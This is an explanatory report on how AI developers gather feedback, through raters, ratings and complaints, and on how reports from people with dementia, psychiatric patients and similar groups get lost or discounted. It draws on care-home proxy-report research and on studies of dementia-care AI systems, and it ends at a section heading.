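# AI feedback from people whose reports are discounted: dementia, childhood, psychiatric detention and a second language

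## How AI systems collect feedback and where a report can be lost

AI feedback is what people tell the makers of an AI system about how well it works. Developers train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's judgements of their answers, and keep correcting them after release using users' ratings and complaints. Companies that sell other AI products, from bedroom sensors for hospitals to talking toys, also learn from such reports. But some people seldom give feedback or are disbelieved when they do, including people with dementia, children, detained psychiatric patients and people using a second language. If a developer corrects a system using only other people's reports, it can keep failing these groups without anyone at the company finding out.

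A self-report is a person's own account of their experience, and a proxy report is an account of that experience from a relative, carer or professional. The two often disagree.

### Three routes to the developer

Reports reach a developer from paid raters, from users who leave ratings, and from people who complain.

Developers pay raters, often through a contractor or an online work platform, to compare or score a system's outputs. A rater reads a question and two answers, then follows written guidelines to pick the better answer. Someone else usually wrote the question. If that person was a confused woman of eighty-five, the rater has to guess which answer would have helped her, so the rater's judgement is already a kind of proxy report.

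A user rating is the thumbs up, thumbs down or score that a user gives while using a product. It is first-hand but voluntary, and a click alone doesn't explain why the user gave it. To report a bad answer, the user has to notice that it was bad, find the button and still care enough to press it.

Complaints carry the most detail and take the most effort to make. A complaint channel is any way to report a harm and ask for a remedy, such as a form in an app, a care home's complaints procedure or a letter to a regulator. To use one, a person has to know that an AI system played a part in what happened, know who runs it, and explain the problem clearly enough for a stranger to follow. A complaint also doesn't become training data automatically. Someone at the company has to read it and act on it, perhaps by making a repair, writing a new rule or preparing a set of examples for the next round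 of training.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference learning means training a system on people's judgements of which of its outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer has the language model write two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a question by predicting how highly people would rate it. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that get high scores from the reward model.

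The link between choices and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for answers A and B. If they are equal, the probability that a rater chooses A is one half, and it approaches 1 as r(A) − r(B) grows. If 75 of 100 raters choose A, the difference in reward that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.10. Only the difference matters, so the rewards could be 1.10 and 0, or 5.10 and 4.

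With thousands of questions, the developer adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison adds one term to the sum that this procedure minimises. People who made no comparisons add no term, yet the reward model still scores the answers they will receive. The 25 raters who chose B may have had a good reason in common, for instance that B used shorter sentences, but the simple version of the method gives each answer a single reward for everyone. Their choices narrow the gap between the rewards for A and B, but training still pushes the language model towards A.

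### Five points of loss

A report sent by any route can be lost at any of five points: nobody asks the person, the person cannot express the answer, someone records it wrongly, someone does not believe it, or people believe it but do not act on it.

An airline employee at an airport once asked the philosopher Sally Haslanger for the name of her husband, who uses a wheelchair, although he was beside her and fully alert. *Epistemic Injustice in Late-Stage Dementia* (Spencer, 2022) retells the story as an example of someone being bypassed before he can speak. An AI developer that recruits all its raters on an online work platform also bypasses care home residents completely, probably without thinking about it.

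Asking people for feedback is of little use if they have no means of answering. Spencer quotes a report by the Care Quality Commission, England's regulator of health and social care, on a home where inspectors used "talking mats", a set of picture aids, with a resident who did not speak. They learned that the resident disliked the bedroom and the food, which the staff had not known. The resident moved the bed every night, and the staff moved it back each morning. Users of an AI system face the same difficulty if they cannot connect a thumbs-down icon with the paragraph above it.

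Wrong records are harder to spot because they look complete. In another home, inspectors found medical notes that called for a pain assessment, and daily summaries that described the same person's "agitation and shouting out". Nobody seemed to have considered that the shouting might be about pain. Software can also make this kind of mistake, for example by logging a user's fourth attempt at the same question as a long, engaged conversation.

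The case of J.N., a psychiatric patient, is an example of disbelief. She feared that her husband was unfaithful, and clinicians mistook the fear for a delusion. *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists* (2023), a letter in the journal *Philosophy of Medicine*, attributes the error partly to the extra credibility they gave her husband's account. The letter replies to critics who had wondered whether this was a moral wrong or simply a mistake. The definition of testimonial injustice below partly answers that question.

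Sometimes people agree with a report but don't act on it. The manager of the home with the moving bed confirmed to the inspectors that some residents needed picture aids to communicate, but nobody had obtained any. The same thing happens when a support desk thanks a customer for a complaint about a chatbot and closes the ticket without addressing the problem.

Each of these failures needs a different fix. Training staff to believe people's reports does not help someone who was never asked for one, and adding a feedback button does not help if support staff close every ticket without acting on it.

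Lost reports do more damage when data are missing not at random, which means that the chance of a report being missing depends on what the user would have reported. For example, if confused users close the window without rating, the remaining ratings come from people whom the answers served well, so the average looks better than the experience was. A fault that deleted every tenth rating, regardless of its score, would leave the average roughly the same. If older users rate less often, but those who rate have had the same experience as those who do not, a developer who knows the users' ages can correct the average by giving each older rater more weight. Weighting by age cannot fully correct the average when the unhappy users within each age group are the ones who do not rate, so someone has to ask them directly.

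### Testimonial injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) coined that term for giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white woman. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury still convicts him. Fricker argues that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty because prejudice has shaped how they perceive him as a speaker. People can therefore commit this kind of injustice without knowing it.

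Fricker calls the injustice systematic when the prejudice behind it affects a person in many parts of life, such as work, education and the courts. Journal referees who distrust a certain research method do the scientists who use it an incidental injustice, because the prejudice doesn't affect them outside publishing. By this definition, the injustice caused by prejudice against people with dementia or a psychiatric diagnosis is plausibly systematic.

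The definition excludes misjudgments that do not come from prejudice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who discusses ethics with a man and gives his opinion little weight because a university website lists him under medical sciences, although he is also an ethicist. Fricker considers this an innocent error and finds no testimonial injustice. She reaches the same verdict even if the ethicist's web search was hopelessly careless. By this test, the clinicians who misjudged J.N. did her a testimonial injustice only if prejudice led them to it, and their error alone does not settle that.

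The wider term "discounted report" is therefore useful for any report that receives less weight than its reliability warrants, whether because of prejudice, haste, a bad form, a software rule or something else. Spencer cites a study in which care home residents with dementia had no interaction with anyone 80.7% of the time. She connects such neglect with what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which prejudice silences people in advance because nobody approaches them. Prejudice could explain that figure, but so could understaffing.

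### Gestures as testimony

Fricker built her account of testimonial injustice around telling. Spencer argues that this excludes people who have lost language, and uses late-stage dementia as her test case. She starts from Fricker's idea of an epistemic subject as someone who can take part in practices through which people share or pool information. People without speech do this when they point to the place that hurts, push away what they do not want, nod, frown or squeeze a hand. Spencer also draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's claim that people grasp the meaning of a gesture directly, so that someone who sees a shaken fist sees anger without having to infer it. If gestures can convey knowledge, prejudice can block them as it blocks speech, which Spencer calls non-verbal testimonial injustice. For example, an onlooker who thinks of people with dementia as childlike or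 "not all there" may mistake a message for a reflex.

Spencer asks the reader to imagine smoking outside a hospital. A nurse points firmly at the cigarette and shakes his head, and the smoker puts it out. She then imagines a person with dementia making the same gesture, slowly and with a shaking hand. The smoker may turn away before the gesture is finished, or attribute it to a delusion. Fricker observed that an accent can raise or lower a speaker's credibility, and Spencer thinks the style of a gesture does the same.

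One objection is that interpreting a gesture is not receiving testimony. A person who tells somebody something gives their word, which the hearer can accept or refuse, and a wince does not do that. Later in her book, Fricker herself separates informants, who tell us things, from mere sources of information, such as a guest who comes in shaking her umbrella and so shows that it is raining. On this view, a carer who misses a wince has overlooked evidence but has not disbelieved anyone, though the oversight may be negligent and may leave someone in pain for days.

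Spencer addresses this difficulty in a note. She grants that intended gestures are closer to speech than unintended ones, but she doesn't separate them because both show that a person has something to convey. The extension seems sound for pointing, nodding and pushing away, but much less secure for unintended expressions, such as a grimace during sleep. A resident who points at a sore hip is telling the nurse something without words, and a nurse who ignores it because residents "always do that" wrongs the resident much as the jury wronged Robinson.

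Interpreting gestures also raises a practical difficulty. One of Spencer's examples is a film of a practitioner, Naomi, with Gladys, a woman with dementia who hardly speaks. Gladys claps her hand on the arm of her chair, and slows down to match the song when Naomi starts to sing. Spencer says that Naomi can perceive Gladys's joy directly, which may be true, but Gladys cannot confirm it. An observer has to decide what a gesture means before deciding whether to believe it, whereas a spoken report leaves only the second decision. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell afterwards whether the observer misread the person or dismissed her.

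### How thin the direct evidence is

Few researchers have directly studied how people with dementia experience this. In *I’m still here and my opinion matters*, Calabrese, Brigiano and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in November 2024 for work on dementia and epistemic injustice, Fricker's broader term for wrongs done to people as knowers. They found 3,999 unique records, plus a few from other sources. Ten works met their criteria: seven theoretical reflections, a case study, an interview study and a study that combined interviews with focus groups.

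The review contradicts itself on whether any of its ten studies interviewed people with dementia. One passage says that none did. Another describes a study of patient organisations that interviewed people with dementia and people with autism but did not report the two groups separately. At most, then, one of the ten studies interviewed people with dementia, and their answers can't be identified. The search covered only English-language work and relied on Fricker's vocabulary, so it would have missed a study of untreated pain in care homes that never used her terms. There is little evidence on testimonial injustice under that name, but there may be much more on the separate points where a report can be lost.

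Some of the works that Calabrese and colleagues included help to explain the gap. Ethics committees apply strict rules on informed consent, gatekeepers control researchers' access to residents, and some researchers admit people by their score on a short cognitive test, which excludes low scorers who might still manage a free conversation. The study of patient organisations found that representatives tended to discount members however they spoke. They regarded members who spoke well as not affected enough to know what the condition is like, and members who struggled to speak as too affected to be credible.

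### Credibility and reliability

Credibility is the weight a hearer gives a report. Reliability is how often that person's reports of that kind turn out to be right. Fricker's rule is that hearers should match credibility to the evidence for reliability. Giving less weight to a report that is actually unreliable is not an injustice, and Spencer agrees that it is fair to doubt a notorious liar.

*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) describes testimonial injustice as credibility below reliability and measures the deficit as the difference between the two. If a person's reports are right 80% of the time and a system weights them as if they were right 50% of the time, the deficit is 0.3. If the reports are right only half the time, the deficit is zero. Quaresmini and colleagues count a deficit as injustice only when it is systematic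 and follows the lines of identity prejudice, and they do not claim that a number captures everything wrong with disbelieving someone. The calculation also requires a figure for reliability, which is usually missing for the people this report covers.

The earlier example with 100 raters shows why a developer has good reason to care about reliability. Suppose that 20 of the raters click at random, while the other 80 prefer A by three to one. The count becomes 70 to 30, and the fitted difference in reward falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Dropping the 20 careless raters restores the difference to 1.10 without treating anyone unfairly. Now suppose the 20 are attentive people with a different need, and all of them choose B. The count is 60 to 40, and the difference falls to 0.41. Dropping them also restores 1.10, but it throws away sound reports. A single round of choices may not show which group the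 developer is dealing with. Asking the same questions again a week later would help, because attentive raters tend to repeat their answers and random clickers do not.

A person's reliability also varies with the subject. Someone may be wrong about the day of the week but right about whether the soup is too hot. Spencer cites work suggesting that hearers often overlook this in people with dementia, assuming that the illness has gone further than it has and discounting them for abilities they have not yet lost.

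In five preregistered experiments with 1,908 participants on Prolific, an online research platform, Isern‐Mas and Viciana tested how much people discount what psychiatric patients say. Participants read short descriptions of clinical and everyday situations and judged how credible the speaker was. They rated psychiatric patients as slightly less credible than comparable people who were not patients, and the small size of the gap surprised the researchers. The gap was larger among participants who doubted that epistemic injustice is a real problem. The result is evidence against the idea that everyone dismisses psychiatric patients out of hand, but it is weaker evidence about hospital wards, where staff know the diagnosis, work under pressure and may have to act on what they decide to believe.

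The standard used to judge whether a person's report is reliable, such as a professional's assessment or data from a device, may itself be unreliable. *The relationship between capacity and credibility*, a 2025 article on mental capacity law, warns that prejudice can enter professional assessments because assessors judge how credible a person is while deciding whether that person can make a decision. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* considers patients who disagree with software that infers their mental state from digital data. It argues that they start at a disadvantage because clinicians tend to give scientific data too much weight against a patient's own experience. Clinicians can use sensor data to check a patient's account only if someone has first tested the sensor, and on a question such as how the patient feels, that test will itself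 depend on what patients say.

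## Care home residents with dementia and the people who answer for them

Many care home residents cannot complete a questionnaire, so researchers who study their quality of life often rely on proxy reports. Some research teams have asked the resident, a member of staff and a relative the same questions, so the three accounts can be compared.

Griffiths, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures*, studied 726 residents of 50 English care homes who were taking part in a trial of a method for improving dementia care. The residents were 85 on average, and about three-quarters were women. The trial excluded people who spent most of their time in bed or had entered an end-of-life care programme, so it missed some of the frailest. Every resident had a staff proxy, usually the care worker with particular responsibility for them. The team also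 recruited 197 relatives and friends who visited at least once every two weeks.

The team used four questionnaires. Residents answered the QOL-AD, and proxies answered the DEMQOL-Proxy and QUALID. Residents, staff and relatives all answered the fourth, the EQ-5D-5L, so the comparison between them depends on it. It asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each question has five possible answers, from no problems to the most severe. Researchers turn the answers into one score using values that members of the public have given to different states of health, so even a self-reported score includes other people's opinions of how bad each problem is. A score of 1 means no problems, and the lowest possible score is −0.281.

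Only 377 of the 726 residents completed self-reports, although a researcher went through the questions with them. Some were too tired or bored to continue, and Griffiths and colleagues think severe dementia prevented others from answering. *How do quantitative studies involving people with dementia report experiences*, a review of British research, reports that 47.4% of residents completed the QOL-AD at the start of the trial and 35.8% of those still taking part completed it 16 months later.

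The residents who answered had milder dementia than those who did not. Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations*, reanalysed this trial and two studies of people living at home. People with missing EQ-5D answers averaged 2.42 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, and people with complete answers averaged 1.44. If residents also gave up because they were having a bad week, the reports are missing not at random.

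Griffiths and colleagues therefore compared scores for the same residents. Where a resident and a staff member had both answered, the average was .78 by self-report and .53 from staff. Where a resident and a relative had both answered, it was .69 by self-report and .41 from relatives. (Their table of starting scores gives a higher self-report average, .868, and they do not explain the difference.)

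### Agreement about individuals

If staff scored every resident 0.25 too low, researchers could fix the problem by adding 0.25 to each staff score. That only works if staff and residents agree about who is doing well and who is doing badly. Researchers often measure such agreement with weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, the disagreement between two answers is the number of steps between them. The chance level is the average disagreement expected after randomly shuffling the staff's ratings among the residents. If the real pairs differ by 1 step on average and the shuffled pairs by 1.25 steps, kappa is 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

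Griffiths and colleagues compared EQ-5D answers and found a kappa of .121 between residents and staff, .170 between residents and relatives, and .323 between staff and relatives. A kappa of .121 means that residents and staff disagreed about 88% as much as they would have if the staff's ratings had been assigned to residents at random.

Kappa also falls when one side consistently gives lower scores, so these figures partly reflect the gap in averages. Correlations ignore a constant gap, and residents' scores correlated at only .18 with staff's but at .45 with relatives'. Relatives gave the lowest scores, yet they were better than staff at telling which residents would rate themselves higher. That result comes from just 81 pairs. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, found the reverse in Japanese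 home care, where nurses' ratings correlated with self-reports at .351 and families' at .236. It is unclear whether staff or relatives generally make better proxies.

A small gap in averages can also hide large disagreements. Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, compared self-reports and proxy reports for 1,330 people with dementia in eight European countries, 476 of them in care institutions. On a scale from 13 to 52, the residents of institutions rated themselves at 32.5 on average, and staff rated them at 31.5. That gap is within the three points that Römhild and colleagues had decided in advance was acceptable. But for individual residents, about 95% of the staff ratings were between 13.4 points below and 11.4 points above the resident's own. A manager could use the staff ratings to estimate the average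 for a large group of similar residents, but not to find out how a particular resident would rate their own quality of life.

### Self-care and pain

Looking at one question at a time makes it easier to ask whether residents or staff are right. For each EQ-5D question, the table gives the share of people with no problems, reported by Griffiths and colleagues, and the kappa of agreement between paired residents and staff, which Hussain and colleagues calculated from the same trial.

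| Question | Residents (377) | Staff (726) | Relatives (167) | Kappa, residents and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 66% | 37% | 19% | 0.31 |
| Self-care | 76% | 14% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Usual activities | 81% | 64% | 25% | 0.15 |
| Pain or discomfort | 72% | 72% | 46% | 0.16 |
| Anxiety or depression | 73% | 69% | 46% | 0.20 |

Residents and their staff proxies disagreed most about self-care, which means washing and dressing. They picked the same one of the five answers only 20.1% of the time. The staff are probably more accurate about who needs help, since they do the washing and dressing. Three-quarters of the 726 residents were also at the two most severe stages of the dementia scale the trial used, and people at those stages usually need help to dress.

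Staff can also be wrong about residents. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some residents were embarrassed to admit needing help, but also that staff may overstate residents' problems because they take over tasks to save time. A woman whose carer always buttons her cardigan may never get to show that she can do it herself. She may also say that she has no problems with dressing because someone dresses her every morning and it goes smoothly.

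Some residents may have misunderstood the questions. *Can care staff accurately assess health-related quality of life*, an analysis of another care home trial, raises the possibility that residents with poor cognition tend to answer "no problems" when a question is hard to interpret. If so, this seemed to affect their answers about mobility, self-care and usual activities, but not about pain or anxiety. An implausible answer about washing is therefore not a good reason to dismiss what the same resident says about pain.

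Staff reported no pain problems for 72% of residents, the same share as residents reported for themselves, but the two groups could still disagree about which residents were in pain. If 28 of 100 residents say they are in pain, and a staff member who has never met them picks 28 names at random, the two rates match. Yet on average only about 8 of those names belong to residents who say they are in pain. The staff member misses about 20 others who do and names about 20 who say they are not in pain. The two lists still agree on about 60 of the 100 residents, mostly people who are on neither list.

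The two 72% figures also cover different groups, because staff rated all 726 residents but only 377 residents rated themselves. In Hussain and colleagues' matched pairs, the resident and the staff member gave the same answer about pain 57.4% of the time, and kappa was only 0.16. Relatives reported far more pain than residents did, yet their answers matched individual self-reports better than staff answers did, with a kappa of 0.42. Most of those family pairs involved people living at home, so the comparison with care staff is rough. None of these figures measures how much pain a resident was really in, and the pain scales discussed later have the same problem.

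### Answering as the resident would

A proxy can give their own opinion of the resident's life or try to answer as the resident would. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference*, pooled 96 studies to compare the two approaches. Because the studies used different scales, they expressed the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. When proxies gave their own view, people with dementia rated their lives 0.532 standard deviations higher than the proxies did. When proxies tried to answer as the person would, the gap was 0.250. Most of the people with dementia in these studies lived at home, and most of the proxies were family members.

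The comparison is not entirely fair, because proxies who received different instructions usually filled in different questionnaires as well. DEMQOL, which asks proxies for the answer they think their relative would give, was the exception to the usual pattern, with proxies averaging 94.30 and people with dementia 92.24. But the self-report version has 28 scored questions and a top score of 112, while the proxy version has 31 and a top score of 124. Engel and colleagues appear to have compared the raw totals. If they did, proxies could score higher because they had more questions to answer. As a percentage of the possible range, the proxies' average is lower, at 68% compared with 76% for people with dementia.

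DEMQOL-U, a short version that converts answers into health values, fits this explanation. People with dementia scored 0.74 on it and proxies 0.69, although the difference could be due to chance. DEMQOL totals make up 18 of the 62 comparisons behind the figure of 0.250, so the true gap may be larger.

Studies in which proxies answered both ways avoid this difficulty, and Engel and colleagues found two. In one, which used the QOL-AD, people with dementia averaged 34.7, while proxies averaged 29.5 when they gave their own view and 32.1 when they answered as the person would. In the other, which used a version of the EQ-5D, the corresponding scores were .609, .492 and .555. In both studies, asking proxies to answer as the person would roughly halved the gap between their average score and that of the people with dementia.

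An Australian study of 63 care home residents and their relatives, *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* (Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues, 2024), had a less encouraging result. Residents rated their quality of life at 0.768 on average, on a scale where 1 is full quality of life. Relatives averaged 0.666 when they gave their own view and 0.642, slightly further from the residents' average, when they tried to answer as the resident would. Agreement about individuals still improved a little, from 0.507 to 0.557 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. All the relatives gave their own view first, which may have influenced their second answers.

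Two proxies who are both asked to answer as a resident would can still give different answers. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2019) collected 1,056 pairs of DEMQOL-Proxy ratings from staff and families in 86 English care homes for *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia*. The questionnaire asks both groups for the resident's likely answers, but their scores correlated at only 0.35. The median scores were close, at 104 from staff and 101 from families, but when asked for an overall rating, 28% of relatives chose "poor", compared with 10.7% of staff.

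### Why the answers differ

Robertson and colleagues also interviewed 12 staff and 12 relatives about how they had chosen their overall rating. Staff tended to equate good care with a good life. One nurse found the questionnaire upsetting because a low rating made her wonder, "is it something I'm doing?" Relatives tended to compare the resident with the person they had known before the dementia. A niece said of her uncle, "he has no life at all". Relatives who had accepted the illness and the move into care described the present more favourably.

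Residents may use yet another standard, comparing themselves with the people at the next table or expecting less than they once did. Römhild and colleagues call this kind of change a response shift. It would explain why a resident and her daughter can give very different ratings without either being mistaken about the facts. For example, the daughter may remember her mother running a shop, while the mother is pleased that she can still walk to lunch. A difference in standards seems the best-supported explanation for the disagreement between staff and families, because the interviewees described their own standards. The explanation is less secure for residents, whom Robertson and colleagues did not interview about their ratings.

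Among the people living at home in Römhild and colleagues' study, the gap between self-report and proxy report was wider when the family carer felt more burdened. A carer who scored 16 points higher on a burden questionnaire, roughly one standard deviation, rated the person about 1.6 points lower relative to the self-report. The average gap was 4.7 points, so burden accounts for only part of it. Together, all the factors in the analysis explained only 8% of the variation in the gap.

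*Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017), an earlier review of 17 papers, found that distressed or burnt-out staff also gave residents lower quality-of-life ratings. Those residents may really have had worse lives, since a home where staff are miserable is unlikely to be a pleasant place to live. In one of the studies, though, staff distress was associated with a drop of 10.54 points in staff ratings and only 4.64 points in relatives' ratings. The larger drop in staff ratings suggests that their mood affected how they judged residents.

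Robertson and colleagues (2019) found that staff gave higher ratings to residents who were less agitated and had fewer psychiatric symptoms, but also to those with more severe dementia. Staff in homes with fewer staff per resident also gave higher ratings, perhaps because homes hire more people when residents need more help. So did staff who spoke English as their first language, which means a resident's score can change when a different member of staff fills in the form.

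Many clinicians would first explain the gap between residents' and proxies' ratings by loss of insight, since someone with dementia may not notice what they can no longer do. The evidence is mixed. In Engel and colleagues' review, when proxies gave their own view, the gap grew from 0.389 standard deviations in mild dementia to 0.736 in moderate and 1.277 in severe, although the last figure rests on only four comparisons. Hussain and colleagues found that residents often reported improvement in their usual activities while their abilities were declining. We would expect both findings if people were losing insight.

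However, Römhild and colleagues found no link between a person's cognitive score and the size of the gap. Hutchinson and colleagues included 22 residents with no cognitive impairment, who also rated their own lives higher than their relatives rated them, at 0.786 against 0.715. Loss of insight cannot explain the gap in that group. It probably explains some wrong answers about practical abilities, but a gap between self-reports and proxy reports is not itself a sign of lost insight. Treating it as one risks discounting residents for disagreeing with their families.

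Residents may also be reluctant to criticise the people who look after them. For *Interrater Agreement Between Resident‐Self Assessments and Proxy Rated Assessments* (2026), Silvennoinen, Johansson and colleagues surveyed 188 residents of four Finnish care homes about how well they were thriving there. On a scale from 1 to 6, residents rated the staff's kindness 5.5 on average, and nobody rated it below 3. Managers and staff handed out the questionnaires, and most residents had help filling them in. A resident might well hesitate to call the staff unkind if a staff member was writing down the answer.

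Agreement between residents and staff on kindness was low (kappa 0.22), but that alone doesn't prove that residents held back, because kappa can be low when nearly everyone gives a high score, even if most answers are close together. The residents were also willing to complain about other things, giving an average of only 3.6 for having something interesting to do during the day. Fear of offending staff is a plausible reason for high ratings of staff, but a weaker explanation for the English results, because researchers asked those questions and they were about health.

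The Finnish study gives another example of averages that match while individual answers differ. Residents' average rating for receiving help suited to their needs was 5.2 and relatives' was 5.1, but kappa was only 0.20. Silvennoinen and colleagues used quadratic weights, which count a two-step disagreement as four times as serious as a one-step disagreement, so their kappas are not directly comparable with those of Griffiths and colleagues.

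### Self-reports as dementia becomes more severe

Researchers have tried to find the point at which people can no longer answer dependably. One method is to ask residents to think aloud while they fill in a questionnaire, and check whether they understand each question and whether their answer fits what they just said. *Exploring older people's understanding of the QOL-ACC* describes a study that did this with the questionnaire Hutchinson and colleagues used. Residents who scored 20 or more on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, could report reliably. Hutchinson and colleagues cite the same research for a threshold of 17. Both scores fall within mild to moderate impairment on the cut-offs they used.

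The threshold is specific to that questionnaire and should not be taken as a general limit. *How do older adults receiving aged care services understand and respond* (Lay, Crocker and colleagues, 2023) used the think-aloud method to study the EQ-5D-5L. Hutchinson and colleagues report that the study found substantial problems with the questions and answer options. Some difficulties are unrelated to dementia. In the QOL-ACC study, residents with and without cognitive impairment struggled to describe only "today" when their pain or happiness varied from day to day.

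Researchers also check whether a person's answers fit together, using Cronbach's alpha. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, alpha for the EQ-5D was .69 for residents, .67 for relatives and .62 for staff. The residents who managed to answer were at least as consistent as their proxies. This is only modest evidence of reliability, because someone who says "no problems" to everything is also consistent. Asking the same residents again a few days later would be more informative.

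Agreement between residents and proxies falls as dementia gets worse. For mobility, Hussain and colleagues found a kappa between residents and staff of 0.52 in mild, 0.26 in moderate and 0.08 in severe dementia. Residents probably become less reliable, but the proxies' task also gets harder, because a resident who says less gives them less to go on. The fall in agreement doesn't show how much each of these contributes. About half of the people with severe dementia also had missing EQ-5D answers, so the results for that group describe those who could respond rather than the group as a whole.

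How well carers and people with dementia agree depends on the subject of the question as well as the severity of the illness. *Carers’ recognition of concurrent visual impairment in dementia* reports that carers and people with mild to moderate dementia agreed well about problems with eyesight. A carer can see someone miss the edge of a table, and the person has a clear experience to describe. "Life as a whole" is much harder to check, and Römhild and colleagues found a kappa of 0.02 for agreement on it.

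### When a proxy report can replace a self-report

Hussain and colleagues propose that, for people in care homes, staff answer the questions about mobility, self-care and usual activities, and the resident answers those about pain and about anxiety or depression. This is sensible for walking and washing, which staff can see. It is more doubtful for usual activities, because staff and relatives disagreed so widely about them and a resident may have her own idea of what hers are.

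Their evidence for preferring staff is also partly circular. They favoured staff reports because these changed in step with scores for symptoms and abilities, but in care homes staff often supply those scores too, as they did for agitation, the main outcome of the English trial. They also recommended asking residents about pain, but nobody's pain ratings followed the symptom scores closely, so this recommendation depends mainly on the argument that proxies struggle to judge what another person feels. That argument is good, but it doesn't help when a resident cannot answer at all.

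For those residents, proxy reports may be the only practical source of information on a large scale. *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents’ quality of life*, a study in English care homes, used staff proxies because observing residents and adapting interviews to them take time and training. A proxy can record that a resident has stopped eating or cries every evening, and a nurse should act on that without waiting for a self-report. The proxy's opinion that the resident is content is much weaker evidence and should not overrule a resident who says otherwise. Griffiths and colleagues suggest spreading the questions over several conversations or choosing a better time of day, which could recover some of the self-reports their study lost to tiredness.

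Combining self-reports and proxy reports can also make comparisons misleading. Australia is adding quality of life to the information it publishes about care homes, and will use proxy reports for residents who cannot answer. Suppose two homes have equally happy residents, who would give their lives an average rating of 0.768 if they could all answer, while proxies would give an average of 0.642. If proxies answer for 20% of residents in one home and 60% in the other, the homes' averages are about 0.74 and 0.69. The home with more residents with severe dementia looks worse, although its residents are just as happy. An AI company would make the same mistake if it pooled residents' ratings of a product with their carers' ratings. Römhild and colleagues recommend analysing self-reports and proxy reports separately and always stating who answered.

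## AI systems in dementia care and who is asked whether they work

Developers of AI systems for dementia care also have to choose whether to ask the person with dementia or someone else. Researchers published studies of four such systems in 2026, and each team asked a different mix of people.

In *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) describe a system that shows reminders on tablets around the home and sends alerts and summaries to a carer. They interviewed 10 carers before the home trials, and one person with dementia joined an interview. Two advisers with "lived experience" helped plan the interviews and interpret the answers, but Lai and Mihailidis do not say whether either has dementia.

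Speaking Memories is a robot that talks with people about their own photographs. Zhao, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture*, gave one survey to people with dementia and a different one to their carers. Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, used a language model to simulate a person with dementia who needs help with a task such as brushing their teeth, and asked 14 dementia-care experts how realistic the simulation was. A team in Vienna built a tool that drafts care notes from audio recordings. Koeszegi (2026) reports that 24 care workers and 19 residents helped design it over 15 months.

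| System | Who gave feedback | Main questions | A complaint the design could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remindful | 10 carers, one person with dementia, two advisers, then two households | What do carers need to know, and are the alerts useful? | The reminders are wrong, and they upset me |
| Speaking Memories | 11 people with mild impairment or early dementia, and carers | Is the robot pleasant and easy to use? Did the person seem happy? | I did not want to do this today |
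| Simulator | 14 experts | Does this behaviour fit the chosen stage of dementia? | People at my stage are not all like that |
| Austrian tool | 24 care workers and 19 residents during design, then two care workers who rated reports | Is the report good, and how much of it is usable? | That is not what I told the nurse |

### What a missed reminder means

When a Remindful reminder appears, the person can tap Done, Do Later or Not Done. Lai and Mihailidis tried Remindful in two homes. A man whose granddaughter helped care for him responded to 120 of 144 reminders in four weeks. A man who lived with his wife responded to 252 of 979 in eight weeks, or about 26%.

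The second man's wife explained that he sometimes did the task after the reminder had disappeared from the screen. The couple were also often out at appointments. Someone reading only his log might conclude instead that he was ignoring the reminders or that his dementia was getting worse. Both households had trouble with the touchscreen ("my finger is too big", the first man explained), and at least one bedroom tablet did not work. The log could also show tasks as done when they weren't, because the first man sometimes tapped Done without doing them. Lai and Mihailidis conclude that developers should not treat the log as a record of what people did, and it is an even poorer record of whether they wanted the reminders.

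The second man did complain about them. His wife told the researchers that he had protested, "I'm telling you I did it and you said I didn't do it," and had added that he no longer knew what he had really done, a serious effect for a memory aid to have. None of the three buttons expresses this complaint, and the optional follow-up question appears only after someone taps Done. Carers, by contrast, could rate alerts and send feedback through the system.

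Carers' reports were still useful. The granddaughter noticed that the first man did not realise the spoken reminders were for him, and thought he might be mistaking them for the television. The team added his name to the reminders, and he began to recognise that they were for him. But carers' feedback can also be missing. The second man's wife was ill herself and had no time to read the summaries or note why he had missed a reminder. If the most burdened carers give the least feedback, carers' ratings are also missing not at random, and a developer who relies on them will hear mostly from households that are coping.

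### A robot that people may not want to talk to

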